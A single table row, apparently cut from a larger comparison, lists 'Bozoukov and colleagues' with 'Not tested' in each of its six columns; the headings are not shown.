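| Bozoukov and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
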